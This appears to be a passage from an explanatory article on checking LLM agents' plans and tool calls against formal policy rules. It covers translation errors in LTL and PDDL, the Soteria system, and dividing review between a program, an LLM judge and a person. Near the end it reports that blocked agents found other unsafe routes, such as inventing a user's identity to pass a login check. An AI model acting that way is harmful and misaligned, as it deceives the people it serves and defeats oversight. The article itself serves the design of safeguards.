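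Checking the plan in advance prevented violations in only three more tasks for one model and one more for the other. Agents often depart from their plans, as Oota and colleagues also found, so a valid plan doesn't guarantee a valid run. Anyone who controls the agent's tools should therefore check the tool calls too. This costs more. With GPT-5.4 mini, the average airline task cost 12.5 cents with Soteria and 3.1 cents without safeguards.

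### A sound checker with the wrong rule

A checker is sound if every plan it accepts satisfies the rules it was given. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) warned that VAL's many speed optimisations made it hard to confirm that the program matched the definition of PDDL, and they developed a validator in Isabelle/HOL, software for writing machine-checked proofs. Even if a checker is proved sound, someone may have translated a rule incorrectly.

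Translation into a formal language is less reliable than the check itself. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a test in which GPT-4o wrote planning problems in PDDL. About 96% had valid syntax, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Small models can show the same gap in LTL. In *LTLGuard* (2026), extra tools helped Mistral 7B write valid syntax 92.8% of the time, but only 38.5% of its formulas were correct.

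Newer models do better. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that they often translate a requirement correctly within a few attempts when its structure is clear, but that they often reversed the "if-then" in one requirement. In the refund rule, that mistake would turn "if there is a refund, there must be an earlier check" into "if there is a check, there must be a later refund". The checker would then accept a refund with no check, and reject an agent that checked an order and rightly refused to refund it.

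People make translation errors too. In Soteria's airline policy, compensation should be $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula printed in the paper allows either amount, and a separate rule allows either flight status. As printed, these rules would let an agent pay $100 per passenger for a delay and still count as fully compliant.

Testing each rule on plans with known answers can reveal such errors. For the refund rule, the test plans should include a correct plan, the same plan with the two steps swapped, a plan that refunds the wrong order, and a plan with no refund.

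Reviewers who can't read a formula can check it by looking at examples. In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026) had one language model write a farm robot's plan and another write an LTL formula from the same request. A program generated sequences of actions that satisfied the formula, and a reviewer decided whether they matched the request. A model checker then checked the plan against the approved formula.

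In the experiments, the reviewer was a third language model. The system succeeded in 63 of 70 attempts, but on two of the 14 missions it succeeded in only two of five attempts each. When a plan and a formula conflict, the model checker can't identify which one is wrong. Zuzuárregui and Carpin assume the formula is wrong until the reviewer approves it, and then assume the plan is wrong. If the models that write the plan and the formula misread the request in the same way, the model checker may find no conflict.

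### Writing rules and matching steps

The most common complaint about formal checking is that someone has to write the rules. For Soteria, this took a few hours for each of the three groups of tasks. A language model drafted the rules, and people compared them with the written policy clause by clause. While auditing the results, they corrected some rules and added others, ending up with 98. New tasks would probably reveal more gaps in the rules.

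A program can also learn rules from records of which actions succeeded and failed. Bui and colleagues recovered 14 of 16 preconditions this way. But this works only if breaking a rule makes the action fail. Mohammadi's simulated refund tool pays out whether or not the agent has checked eligibility, so its records would contain no failures to learn from. Many safety rules can also be broken without the action failing, so people have to write them.

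If a plan is written in free text, someone or something also has to match each sentence to named actions. "Make sure the customer qualifies, then send the money" contains two actions, while "sort out the refund" could mean several things. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o often wrote valid formulas with names that weren't in the list it was given. Even with five examples in the prompt, only 14.7% of its formulas had the right meaning.

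A wrong match can hide an ordering error. If a model labels "ask whether the customer wants a refund" as an eligibility check, the program will accept a refund as the next step. The matching model should choose only from a fixed list and flag doubtful matches for a person to review. Software agents mostly avoid this problem because they already act through named tools.

Blocking a bad step also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which safeguards blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, the agents found other unsafe routes, such as inventing a user's identity to pass a login check. Soteria's results suggest that showing the agent a permitted way forward can help.

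Finally, rules cover only what somebody thought to write down. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds in a field about 285 feet long. The steps were in the right order, but the robot would have driven out of the field. Someone could add a rule about field boundaries, but no practical list will cover everything that makes instructions clear, complete and sensible.

### Dividing the work

The practical answer is to use a program for order and preconditions, an LLM judge for clarity, completeness and sense, and a person to review the rules. Suppose an agent writes this plan:

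1. Confirm who the customer is and find the order.
2. Refund $60 to the customer's card.
3. Check that the order qualifies for a refund.
4. Tell the customer that it's sorted.

A language model first matches the text to named actions, splitting step 1 into two.

| Who checks | What they check | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Order and preconditions | The refund comes before the eligibility check |
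| LLM judge | Clarity, completeness and sense | The message doesn't mention the amount or when the money will arrive, and the plan doesn't cover an order that fails the check |
| Human reviewer | The rules and doubtful matches | The rule requires a check but not a positive result |

The agent moves the eligibility check before the refund, adds a path for orders that don't qualify and rewrites the message. The reviewer changes the rule to require that the check has confirmed this particular order is eligible. The corrected rule protects every later plan, whereas the judge has to read each new plan from scratch.

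The judge shouldn't be able to overrule the program, however sensible the plan sounds. If the program wrongly rejects a plan, a person should correct the rule or the match. If the program accepts a plan but the judge flags its order, a person should review that too, because the judge may have detected a constraint that nobody wrote down.
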